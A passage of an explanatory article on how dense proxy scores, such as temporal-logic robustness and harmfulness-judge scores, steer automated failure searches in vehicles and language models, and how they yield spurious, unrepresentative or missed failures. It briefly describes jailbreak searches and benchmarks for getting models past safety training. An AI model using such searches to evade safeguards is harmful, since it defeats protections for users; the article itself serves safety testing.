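# Dense proxy scores that guide searches for AI failures, and how they mislead

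## Why searches for failures use graded scores

A failure search is an automated procedure for finding conditions under which a machine or program goes wrong. Finding no failures does not prove that none exist. Engineers run these searches on car transmissions, aircraft collision-avoidance software and self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. AI developers run them on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The controller, vehicle or model being tested is called the system under test. Testers usually treat it as a black box, meaning they give it inputs and observe its outputs without reasoning from its inner workings, which may be unknown or too complicated.

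Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. When the requirement is a formal statement, searching for any violation of it is called falsification.

The search runs in a loop. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes one on a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test consists of ten numbers, seven throttle positions and three brake positions spread over 50 seconds. The search program picks the numbers, and the simulator turns them into continuous pedal movements and runs the car. A monitor then computes a score from the resulting speeds, which is the margin left below the limit. The search program uses the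 earlier tests and their scores to pick the next ten numbers. It stops when the score drops below zero, which means that the car broke the limit, or when it has used all its allotted simulations. In this paper a language model picks the numbers. Older tools use numerical optimisers, some of which generate new tests from the best-scoring old ones.

### What a pass leaves out

The loop could also run on a plain pass or fail. But if the system fails once in a million runs, random testing needs a million runs on average to reach the first failure. A million runs give only about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and a 95 percent chance takes about three million. The passes along the way are evidence that failures are rare, but they don't help locate the failures, because every pass gives the same result.

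Rare failures still matter in a system that many people use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. They put 313 harmful requests to several small open models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each 10,000 times.

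Driving has the same difficulty. Liu and Feng (2024) say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that measuring the safety of a self-driving car by ordinary road testing would take hundreds of millions of miles. They also calculate how much noise uninformative runs add to the training of a neural network, such as one that learns to steer surrounding traffic to provoke a crash. The network improves by estimating, from a batch of data, in which direction to adjust itself. Suppose a share p of the data comes from critical events and the rest contributes nothing to the adjustment on average. Then, under one further independence assumption, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate that counts only the critical events, which is at least a million times the variance if p is one in a million.

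A graded score shows how close each passing run came to failure. A car that stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian and one that stops ten metres away both pass, but the first result suggests where to look next. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such a score turns the search for failures into an optimisation problem, so the search can favour less safe runs instead of sampling blindly.

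How much a graded score helps depends on the problem. For the speed limit above, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, while the best tool in a 2025 competition needed 4.8 simulations on average. That tool also fits a simplified model of the car's dynamics, so the score is not the only reason it did better. The language model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues broke the limit on its first simulation every time, before it had received any score, presumably because it could infer what to do from the word "throttle". For an engine speed limit in the same car, where violations are common, random sampling found one after 7.6 simulations on average.

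*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the score. Three search algorithms tried to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. All three found collisions quickly in an easy scenario where the score included the final distance between car and pedestrian. In a harder scenario without the distance term, the search based on deep reinforcement learning (a neural network that learns by trial which actions bring reward) found none in 100 iterations. The other two still succeeded, but only one of them did when the scenario had twice as many steps. The pedestrian also started further away in the harder scenarios, and only unlikely behaviour led to a crash, so the missing distance term may not be the only cause of the failures. Still, the deep reinforcement learning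 search, which failed first, depended most on a reward to follow, and it had found the likeliest collisions of the three when the distance term was on.

### The scores in use

Most of these scores fall into three families. Robustness is the signed margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds". Miss distance is how close a run came to the failure event, such as the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. The third family, used for language models, is usually either a classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful or the model's probability of producing a particular sequence of tokens, the word fragments from which it builds its text.

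Many searches on language models look for jailbreaks, which are ways of changing a harmful request so that the model answers it despite its safety training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures whether a model behaves worse on an attack prompt than on the seed prompt it came from. The seed prompt is the plain hazardous request, and the attack prompt is the same request after an adversarial technique has transformed it. At this scale, a classifier or second language model, called a judge, usually decides whether an answer is harmful instead of a person. The judge that Angell and colleagues used returns one of five values between 0 and 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher.

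### The threshold and the slope

The target event is the failure the tester wants to find, such as a collision, a broken speed limit, or an answer that would help someone do harm. The proxy score is a number the tester computes for every test, whether or not the target event occurs, and treats as a measure of how close the test came to it.

Some methods keep the score that guides the search separate from the definition of failure, while others use one number for both. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a method of the first kind, which looks for the most likely failure. It defines failure as a set of events, such as a collision, and adds the distance between car and pedestrian as a separate, optional term to speed up the search. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests teams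 of AI agents, uses one number for both. It counts an episode as a failure when the team's total reward falls below a set level, and it guides the search with the same reward, sign reversed. This works in every environment the paper studies. But the paper acknowledges that the reward cannot distinguish agents whose choices clash from a single agent that plays badly, so a tester who wants only coordination failures will collect other failures too.

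Let c(x) be the score of test x, with low values meaning danger, and let ε be the threshold for failure. According to Corso and colleagues, c(x) ≥ ε should hold exactly when the run is safe. The threshold question is whether a score meets this condition.

The condition doesn't constrain the values above ε. Shuffling the values of all the passing tests while keeping each above ε changes no verdicts, but it changes where the search goes, because until the search finds a failure it has only passing tests to compare. This raises the slope question of whether following the score downhill leads to the failures worth finding. A score can give correct verdicts and still guide the search badly, or guide it well despite incorrect verdicts. Checking a list of reported failures one by one only partly tests whether the verdicts are correct.

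A spurious failure is a test that the search reports as a failure although the target event did not occur. When the score is to blame, the fault is at the threshold, and a small fault there can go a long way in a large search. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests as having drawn a harmful answer, even for a model that never gave one. (The judge of Angell and colleagues must have done better than that on at least one model, Olmo-3-7B, for which the figure was 17.9 percent in all.)

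Spurious failures also have causes other than the score. Testers often search on a stand-in that takes less compute, such as a simplified simulator, and *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) warns that a failure found there may be an artefact of the stand-in. *DreamTest* (2026) addresses failure labels recorded during an agent's training, which may no longer be correct for the finished agent, by rerunning the tests on the final version.

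An unrepresentative failure is a real one that is unlikely in use, has little to do with the system's faults, or belongs to one narrow kind that crowds out the others. The cause is usually the slope of the score that guides the search. The verdict on each test may be correct, but the collection still gives a wrong idea of how the system fails. The ease of finding a failure also does not measure how often it will happen. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Establishing whether the system is at fault can take a long time. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a separate planner to check whether any agent could have completed a task before attributing the failure to the agent under test. For the video game Flappy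 Bird, the planner had up to an hour and a half per task and ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks.

A search can also find nothing even though failures exist. These missed failures are perhaps the most awkward outcome, because the result looks just like that of a safe system. Sometimes the cause is the threshold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives an example where a test for one specific output misses every other wording of the same dangerous instructions. More often, the score stops guiding the search towards a failure. In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues describe scores with plateaus, where every neighbouring test gets the same value, and narrow valleys, where the value drops sharply but only over a small region. A search can also settle in a local optimum, a test that scores lower than all its neighbours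 without being a failure. Their tool therefore restarts from random points and occasionally accepts a worse test, which improves the odds of finding a failure but doesn't guarantee it. Koren and Kochenderfer note that rewarding likely events, in order to find likely failures, may steer the search away from a mature system's failures altogether, because such a system fails only after a series of unlikely events.

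### An invented search with two failure regions

In a hypothetical series of tests, a warehouse robot has to stop short of a barrier. Only its load varies, from 0 to 100 kilograms, and the target event is contact with the barrier. The score is the gap left when the robot stops, which is 47.5 centimetres with no load and shrinks by half a centimetre for every kilogram added. Above 95 kilograms, the robot is too heavy for its brakes and hits the barrier. It also hits the barrier between 30.0 and 30.2 kilograms, where a software fault makes it switch back and forth between two braking programmes. Just outside that band, it brakes normally. In use, one trip in a thousand falls within the band, and one in a million carries more than 95 kilograms.

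The search starts at 60 kilograms. It tries a load 8 kilograms lighter and one 8 kilograms heavier, moves to whichever leaves the smaller gap, and repeats. The gap shrinks from 17.5 centimetres to 13.5, 9.5, 5.5 and finally 1.5 at 92 kilograms.

Suppose first that the simulator models the robot as 2 centimetres too long, so the score indicates contact whenever the gap is under 2 centimetres. The search stops at 92 kilograms and reports a failure, but the failure is spurious because the robot never touched the barrier.

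With the outline corrected, the search takes one more step, to 100 kilograms, and the robot hits the barrier. This failure is real but unrepresentative, because trips with loads this heavy are a thousand times rarer than trips in the band near 30 kilograms. The search had no reason to look in that band, since the gap on either side shows no sign of it. Even if the search had started at 20 kilograms, it would have stepped from 28 to 36 and skipped the band.

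The tester might respond by capping the load at 90 kilograms, reasoning that heavier loads are rare. The search then climbs to 90 kilograms, where the gap is 2.5 centimetres, finds no smaller gap nearby and stops without finding a failure, although one trip in a thousand still ends at the barrier.

The threshold is already correct, but a different slope might help. The software may begin to switch between its braking programmes when the load is within a few kilograms of the band, and switch more often as the load gets closer. If so, a score that falls with the number of switches, but drops below zero only on contact, would lead a search with small enough steps down to 30 kilograms. This score would pass and fail the same tests as the gap.

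## A car's speed limit: scoring runs by temporal-logic robustness

Engineers can write a requirement such as the car's speed limit in signal temporal logic (STL), a logic for quantities that change over time. They can then use a set of arithmetic rules to compute a run's robustness from the STL formula and the record of that run.

### From a formula to a number

The smallest formulas, called atoms, are inequalities about a single instant. The atom "speed at most 120" has a robustness of 120 minus the speed at that instant, which gives 20 at a speed of 100 and −5 at a speed of 125. Operators join atoms into longer formulas. Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, give the usual rules:

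- "not A" has the value of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two values.
- "always A", over a stretch of time, has the smallest value that A takes at any instant in it.
- "eventually A", over a stretch of time, has the largest value that A takes at any instant in it.

"If A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of minus A and B.

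With these rules, a positive value proves that the run satisfied the formula, and a negative value proves that the run violated it. This is true for atoms by construction, and each operator preserves it, so it is true for every formula. If "A and B" has a negative value, the smaller of the two parts' values is negative, so at least one part is false. If "always A" has a negative value, A is false at some instant. If "eventually A" has a negative value, A is false at every instant. If "not A" has a negative value, A has a positive value, so A is true and "not A" is false.

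You can't tell from a robustness score of exactly zero whether a run met the requirement. A run that peaks at 120 scores zero under both "speed at most 120" and "speed below 120", but satisfies only the first.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, prove a stronger result for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. If a run scores 3, any other run whose values stay within 3 of it at every instant also satisfies the formula. If it scores −3, every run that close to it violates the formula. The true safety margin is never smaller than the size of the score, but it can be larger. In their example, a quantity stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2. The score is only 1, because the "or" rule uses the margin for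 each range separately, and both margins are 1.

A more extreme example requires the quantity to be either at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. No run can violate this, yet a run that stays at 0 scores 0, as if it were close to a violation. A search that followed low scores would settle on such runs and never find a violation.

### Two runs on either side of the limit

For the speed limit, the formula is "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed at most 120". Its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

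A test consists of seven throttle positions and three brake positions, called control points. The throttle points range from 0 to 100 and are about 8.3 seconds apart. The brake points range from 0 to 325 and fall at the start, middle and end of the run. A smooth curve connects the points. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two tests that both leave the brake at zero. The first has full throttle at the first three points and none at the other four. The car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the run scores about +0.4 and passes, although the speed goes over 120 shortly afterwards. The second has full throttle at all seven points. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the run scores about −0.2 and is a counterexample.

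The third control point is at 16.7 seconds, so in the first test the throttle has already begun to close when the window ends, and that small difference decides whether the test passes. Opening the throttle fully at four control points lowers the score by only 0.63, and the last two changes don't affect it because they move the pedal only after 25 seconds. The score measures distance in speed, but the search can only move the pedals, so a small margin doesn't mean that a small change to the test will produce a failure.

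The counterexample is real, at least in the simulator, but it may not matter, because it requires a driver to hold the throttle to the floor for 20 seconds without braking. The robustness score doesn't account for how likely a test is.

### Where the score gives no direction

Because "always" takes a minimum and "eventually" a maximum, the score of a whole run often comes from one instant, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time. In both speed-limit runs it is the twentieth second. A car that climbs to 100 and holds that speed gets the same score as one that passes through 100 at the twentieth second while still accelerating hard, although a smaller change would probably make the second car break the limit.

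The critical time is harder to find in nested formulas. One of the paper's examples requires x to reach at least 0 at some point between one and three seconds after every moment in a 10-second stretch. In the run shown, the outer "always" has its minimum at 2 seconds, but that minimum comes from the value of x at 3 seconds. Lowering x slightly at 3 seconds reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54. A search that receives only the score of 0.6 can't identify which part of the run to change.

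Requirements about gears cause a different problem. One standard requirement for the same car, AT51, is that whenever the transmission shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. The gear is a whole number from 1 to 4, so the score can take only a few values, such as 0.5. A run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one that holds it for 20 seconds, although the first nearly failed. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the plateaus and narrow valleys described earlier to cases like this, in which the output is a yes-or-no value or depends closely on one inside the model.

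Ernst and Fejlek (2024) show how plateaus in the score affect different searches in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*. One of their requirements forbids the sequence of a speed above 50 in the first 10 seconds, first gear at some point in the next 10, and fourth gear at some point in the 10 after that. CMA-ES, a common optimiser that samples a cloud of tests and shifts it towards lower scores, found no violation in ten runs. It almost always stopped at once because it was on a plateau, where neighbouring tests all had the same score. A simpler hill-climbing search found a violation in six of ten runs. It accepts any change that doesn't worsen the score, so it can drift across a plateau. A random walk, which keeps altering the pedal inputs and ignores the score, found a violation in all ten runs, but it had up to 10,000 simulations per run, compared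 with 2,500 for the other two.

### Guided tools against random search

The most extensive comparison of falsification tools is a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the 2025 edition. Each of the seven tools had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The report gives the number of successful trials and the mean number of simulations in those trials. The mean excludes failed trials, so a tool that succeeds rarely but quickly can have a low mean. The teams ran the tools on their own machines, and one of the organisers then checked the submitted counterexamples.

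The report includes uniform random search as a baseline, and the table below shows it next to five of the tools. ARIsTEO and FReaK both fit a model of the system that takes less compute to run, and search on that. ATheNA combines robustness with a second score that engineers design by hand. ForeSee rearranges the robustness calculation so that a quantity with large values cannot hide one with small values. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the scores of untested inputs and uses those estimates to pick the next test.

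AT2 limits the engine speed for 10 seconds. AT6a requires the car to stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. AT6b is the same, except that the car must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. AT54 is the fourth-gear version of AT51. CC5 concerns the gaps in a line of five cars.

| Requirement | Uniform random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | FReaK | Ψ-TaLiRo |
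|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | none | none | none | 406.2 (5 of 10) | 4.8 | none |
| AT2 | 7.6 | 29.0 | 220.7 | 135.6 (7 of 10) | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| AT6a | 74.4 | 24.4 (5 of 10) | 200.6 | 56.8 | 7.4 | 187.4 |
| AT6b | 251.3 | 397.0 (5 of 10) | 191.8 (9 of 10) | 171.5 | 6.2 | 544.6 (9 of 10) |
| AT51 | 923.0 (1 of 10) | none | 340.2 (4 of 10) | 15.0 | 8.7 | none |
| AT54 | 932.0 (3 of 10) | 577.2 (8 of 10) | none | 60.7 | 2.4 | 1,008.3 (6 of 10) |
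| CC5 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 75.1 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |

*Mean simulations to the first violation, with the number of successful trials where it was below ten.*

Random search never found a run that broke the speed limit, and three of the five guided tools did no better. The score does give the search a direction, because more throttle and less brake move it toward a violation. But violations occupy a very small part of the input space, since even a test with full throttle until 16.7 seconds can pass.

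On AT2, random search did better than every tool except FReaK. On AT6a it needed fewer simulations than ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo, and on AT6b fewer than ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo. On CC5 it needed the fewest simulations on average. When violations are this common, a guided search can lose time refining its early tests while random search keeps trying new ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo. It had 1,500 simulations to cover all of a model's requirements together, and it searched for a violation of any of them instead of concentrating on one. It also samples 100 tests before it starts using the scores, so its result on AT2, 9.7 simulations against 7.6 for random search, is weak evidence about whether the score helps.

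ATheNA's search minimises a weighted average of robustness and the hand-made score. The team set the weights for each requirement to reflect their confidence in the two scores, giving robustness 0.4 on the speed limit and zero on AT51 and AT54. They designed the hand-made scores by reverse-engineering the car model. For AT51, the score rewards heavy braking and throttle settings near 35, 0 and 50 percent at the first three control points. ATheNA found violations of AT51 in four trials, while random search found them in one. On AT54, ATheNA found none and random search succeeded in three trials, so a hand-made score can mislead a search even when it has a clear slope.

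The shape of the inputs also matters, sometimes more than the score. In the format used for the table, each team could choose how the pedals move between control points. In a second format, the pedals hold each position and then jump to the next. With jumping pedals, random search broke AT51 in all ten trials, after 20.5 simulations on average, and AT54 in all ten after 47.9. FReaK needed 103.0 on AT54 in that format. The formulas and their plateaus are the same in both formats. ForeSee used jumping pedals in both, which probably explains much of its lead over random search on these two requirements in the table. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that engineers must understand a model well to choose the control points, because too many make the search space unmanageable and too few may rule out the inputs that cause a failure.

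Scores can also mislead people about how common failures are. Part-X, another optimiser from the Ψ-TaLiRo team, fits statistical estimates to the scores and derives a 95 percent confidence range for the share of inputs that violate a requirement. For AT6a the range was 11.8 to 24.7 percent. If that were right, random search would need fewer than nine simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 74.4, and Part-X needed 134.3. For AT51, Part-X found no violations and both ends of its range were zero, but random search found a violation. Khandait and colleagues publish these ranges without analysing them in depth.

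Uniform random search is still not a good general method. Ernst and Fejlek ran several searches ten times on each of 74 requirements, so each search could succeed at most 740 times. Uniform random search succeeded 307 times. Hill climbing, the best of three score-guided optimisers, succeeded 671 times. Two searches that don't use the score did slightly better. One, with 685 successes, mostly tries simple inputs, such as pedals held at one extreme for a long time. The other, with 703, is Ernst and Fejlek's own method, which aims to produce runs that differ from its earlier ones.

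These totals don't isolate the effect of the score either. The searches without a score had at least 10,000 simulations, each of which counted for every requirement on that model, while the optimisers had 2,500 for each requirement. Ernst and Fejlek also chose some of their method's settings using the same benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that variety in the tests can make up for a missing score. An earlier search by Ernst and colleagues also started with simple inputs, and used robustness only to decide whether a partly finished run had already failed or could no longer fail. It beat the existing tools in their experiments.

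### What the single number leaves out

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented in September 2026, gives a language model more than the score. Its full prompt also contains the names of the inputs and outputs, the formula, samples of the output over time, and the critical time and the values at that time. The model proposes one test at a time and sees the ten most recent tests.

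Using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the tool ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition results, including two ties with FReaK. The ranking compared the number of successful trials first, then the mean number of simulations. On six requirements, including the speed limit, the tool found a violation with its first simulation in all ten trials. It found none on four others, including AT51 and AT54, but it had only 100 simulations per trial, while the competition allowed 1,500. Using fewer simulations doesn't necessarily save time, since each step took an average of 82 seconds on the car benchmark.

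To find out which information helped, the team removed parts of the prompt and repeated the tests with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. With only numbered inputs, their ranges and the scores, the model found a speed-limit violation in nine of ten trials, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When the prompt also gave the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it found one in every trial, after an average of 1.4 simulations. Including the critical time made almost no difference in these tests.

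The pattern was different for AT6a, where the car has to go fast early while the engine stays slow. With numbers alone, the search succeeded seven times and took an average of 42.6 simulations. With names and the formula, it succeeded nine times and averaged 33.9. Adding the output over time raised the successes to ten and cut the average to 15.3, and adding the critical time cut it further to 9.7. So for this requirement, most of the improvement came from information about what happened during the run, which the score compresses into one number.

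The extra information didn't always help. On CC5, the model found a violation in all ten trials when given only the numbers, taking 12.0 simulations on average. With the full prompt, it found one in seven of the ten trials, taking 29.0 on average. On AT51 and AT54, no version of the prompt led to a violation. The team suggests telling the model how engine speed determines the gear, which would give it a direction to search in that the gear score doesn't provide. With only ten trials per prompt, small differences may be due to chance.

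The first-simulation successes also need careful interpretation. On one requirement for a magnet controller, the smaller model succeeded on its first simulation in every trial even without names, a formula or any earlier scores, so neither the score nor the meaning of the names can explain its success. The model may have made a default guess from the ranges in the prompt that happened to work. These benchmarks have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

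### How spurious failures still arise

A negative score guarantees a violation only for the run and formula used to compute it. A failure can still be spurious if the run did not come from the real system, the record of the run has gaps, or the formula is wrong.

Tools that search on a surrogate model, which takes less computation than the original, often run into the first problem. ARIsTEO therefore reruns each apparent failure on the original model. If the failure is spurious, the tool uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again. One version of FlexiFal, another competition entry, adds a constraint to exclude the spurious case before continuing. With this check, a spurious failure uses one simulation of the original model and isn't reported to the tester. The check doesn't help if the original model, itself a simulation, differs from the physical car.

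Gaps in the record are harder to notice. FalCAuN, which also took part in the competition, records each run as a sequence of values at separate points in time. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of its reported failures, and they attribute this partly to what happens between those points. Suppose two cars must be at least 15 apart at some moment, and they are that far apart for only two seconds, between checks five seconds apart. FalCAuN misses that moment and reports a violation that did not happen. With an "always" requirement, a short breach between checks instead makes a failing run look safe. FalCAuN can include the highest and lowest values between checks, but this prevents the error only when the formula has no nested temporal operators.

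Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a verdict from sampled points also holds for the continuous run. The points must be close enough together for the time limits in the formula, and the score must be further from zero than the measured quantity can move between two points. If the speed can change by at most 0.5 between measurements, a margin of 2 is enough but 0.42 is not. A search that stops at the first value below zero will often end with a score too close to zero for the verdict to carry over to the continuous run.

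The competition also produced real failures that looked spurious. A requirement for an engine's fuel controller allows only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. Some counterexamples used angles so close to this limit that exporting the results rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected them as invalid. Searches that push inputs to the edge of the allowed range tend to produce such cases.

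Finally, the formula may not express what the engineer meant. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a quantity that decays towards zero without ever reaching it. This violates the requirement "eventually at most 0", although an engineer who wanted the quantity to die away would probably accept this behaviour. After 10 seconds of such a decay from 1, the correctly computed score is about −0.00005, so a search would report a failure.

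A badly chosen formula can also hide failures. The speed limit covers only 20 seconds, so the test that exceeds 120 just afterwards counts as safe. In AT6a, the speed limit covers only the first 4 seconds, while the engine condition covers all 30. If a car goes too fast in the third second, the run counts as a failure only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for all 30 seconds. If the driver accelerates hard at second 25 and pushes the engine above that limit, the run passes, even though the first 4 seconds are identical.

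## Engine revs and road speed: when one quantity hides another

The speed limit involves one quantity, but many requirements combine two. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss one such requirement for the same kind of car. Whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car's speed must be above 20. Most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger requires a response.

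Under the robustness rules, the score at each instant is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, and the run's score is the smallest of these values. A violation occurs only when both differences are negative at the same instant, which means the engine is above 4,000 rpm while the speed is below 20.

At 2,000 rpm, the first difference, 4,000 − rpm, is 2,000. The second is 40 at a speed of 60 and −10 at a speed of 10. The score is the larger of the two differences, so it is 2,000 at both speeds, even though the slower car already meets one of the two conditions for a violation. At a speed of 60, the second difference determines the score only above 3,960 rpm, where the first falls below 40. Researchers call this effect masking, and call the trouble it causes for searches the scale problem.

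Masking misleads the search. Over most of the range, only higher revs lower the score, and the simplest way to raise the revs is to open the throttle, which usually makes the car faster too. For example, one car may be at 3,000 rpm and a speed of 15, and another at 3,900 rpm and a speed of 90. The slow car needs another 1,000 rpm without gaining more than 5 in speed. The fast car needs only another 100 rpm, but it also has to lose 70 in speed. The slow car scores 1,000 and the fast car 100, so the search continues from the fast car because its score is lower.

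Suppose the car then reaches 4,100 rpm at a speed of 90. The score is now 70, which comes from the speed. If easing the throttle lowers the speed to 80 and the engine to 3,900 rpm, the score rises to 100. Because this counts as a step backwards, the search may stay at high speed until its simulations run out.

The competition requirement AT6a, which limits the car's early speed if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, has the same structure. A run that reaches a speed of 30 in the first 4 seconds and 4,500 rpm later scores 1,500, because the engine exceeds the 3,000 rpm threshold by 1,500. The speed is only 5 below its limit, but that margin has no effect on the score.

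Joining requirements with "and" also causes masking, because the score is the smallest of their margins. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, describe a requirement that the speed stay below 120 and the engine below 4,780 rpm. The speed margin is never more than 120, so the engine margin can determine the score only when the engine is within 120 rpm of its limit. They therefore expect an ordinary search to look only for violations of the speed limit.

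### Changing the unit

If the engineer records engine speed in revolutions per hour, the limit of 4,000 becomes 240,000, while the car and its violations stay the same. At a road speed of 60, the road-speed term now determines the score only above about 3,999.3 rpm, so the change of unit alone has made the masking worse.

Counting in thousands of revolutions per minute has the opposite effect:

| Unit for engine speed | Score at 3,000 rpm, speed 15 | Score at 3,900 rpm, speed 90 |
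|---|---|---|
| Revolutions per hour | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Revolutions per minute | 1,000 | 100 |
| Thousands of revolutions per minute | 1 | 70 |

With the last unit, the slow car scores better, and the search is rewarded for raising the revs while the speed stays low, which leads toward the violation. A good choice of unit can therefore solve the problem. Akazaki and colleagues make the same point about rescaling, but add that choosing the scale takes expert knowledge.

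The obvious rule is to bring both quantities to a similar size. Zhang and colleagues tested this on requirements that the engine stay below 4,780 rpm and the speed below one of five limits from 133 to 137. They multiplied the speed and its limit by the same power of ten, which doesn't change what counts as a violation. They ran Breach, a widely used falsification tool, 30 times for each limit. The table gives the average number of successful runs for Breach and for their own bandit-guided method, which is explained below.

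| Speed multiplied by | Breach, successes in 30 | Bandit-guided search, successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the speed by ten puts both quantities in the thousands, yet Breach almost never succeeded. The team monitored its runs and found that the search was aimed at the engine limit, which no run of their model could break. Multiplying the speed by 0.01 makes its margin so small that it hides the engine margin almost everywhere, so the search targets the speed limit, the only one that can be broken. Masking is harmless when it hides the right part, but a tester rarely knows in advance which part that is.

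Akazaki and colleagues ask the engineer for this knowledge directly. The engineer draws a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which and with what probabilities, and the search favours tests whose predicted outcomes match the pattern expected in a failure. In their example, the engine limit has a 10 percent chance of being broken and the speed limit 1 percent. The engine limit is 4,780 rpm, the same limit that Zhang and colleagues found unbreakable. The two set-ups may differ, but a wrong guess of this kind would make the search target the wrong limit, just as a badly chosen unit does.

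### When the condition never comes true

If the engine never passes 4,000 rpm, the run satisfies the requirement whatever the road speed. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Because the "if" condition never becomes true, the test doesn't show whether the system would have met the "then" part. The run still gets a score, which can look informative.

In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues give an example from an engine controller. If the accelerator pedal jumps by more than 10 degrees, the ratio of air to fuel must stay within 1 percent of 14.7 for the next 2 seconds. In one test, the pedal jumped by only 9.95 degrees, so the requirement didn't apply. The ratio peaked at 14.767, 0.08 below the upper limit, and the robustness score was also 0.08, which makes it look as if the controller nearly violated the requirement.

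The "if" part can also distort the score of a failing run. In another of their examples, whenever the request signal is at least 4, the grant signal must reach at least 4 within two time units. The requests reach 5 but the grants reach only 1, which is 3 too low. The score is −1, however, because lowering the requests by 1 would also remove the violation. An engineer who ranks failures by score would therefore rank this one by how far the requests exceed 4.

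### Scoring one part at a time

Ferrère and colleagues ask the tester to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, then compute two numbers. Output robustness measures margins only on the outputs and treats every other condition as true or false. Input vacuity measures how far the inputs could change while still determining the verdict on their own. For the pedal test, the output robustness is infinite because no change in the air-to-fuel ratio could cause a violation. The input vacuity is 0.05, the missing fraction of a degree.

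The team used output robustness in a search on the same controller. With the pedal measured in degrees, output robustness and the ordinary score had the same values, and both searches found the same violation. The team then measured the pedal in full revolutions, so the 10-degree threshold became 0.028. The ordinary score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 iterations because it came from moments when the pedal was at rest. At those moments, the condition is false by exactly 0.028, however large the later jump is. The search using output robustness found a violation after 88 iterations.

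A second system, an air controller for a hydrogen fuel cell, gave a weaker result. A yes-or-no input held the ordinary score at 0.5 for most of the search. Output robustness varied more, but searches using either score found no violation.

Declaring inputs and outputs also doesn't help with revs and road speed, since both are outputs. Ferrère and colleagues say the problem of units is separate from the one they set out to solve, but their definition lets the tester measure any chosen set of signals. If the tester measures speed and treats the rev condition as true or false, the score is the lowest value of speed − 20 while the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The unit for revs no longer matters, but every run that stays below 4,000 rpm scores infinity, so the score doesn't help the search reach 4,000 rpm. If the tester measures revs instead, the score is 4,000 minus the highest revs reached while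 the speed is at most 20. Every run that starts from rest includes such moments, so this score gives the search a slope from the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues automate the choice between the parts with a multi-armed bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, who has to find out which pays best while playing them. Here, the machines are the two parts of the requirement. Each round has four steps:

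1. The bandit algorithm picks one part to attack.
2. An optimiser, CMA-ES, proposes a test, using only the earlier tests aimed at that part.
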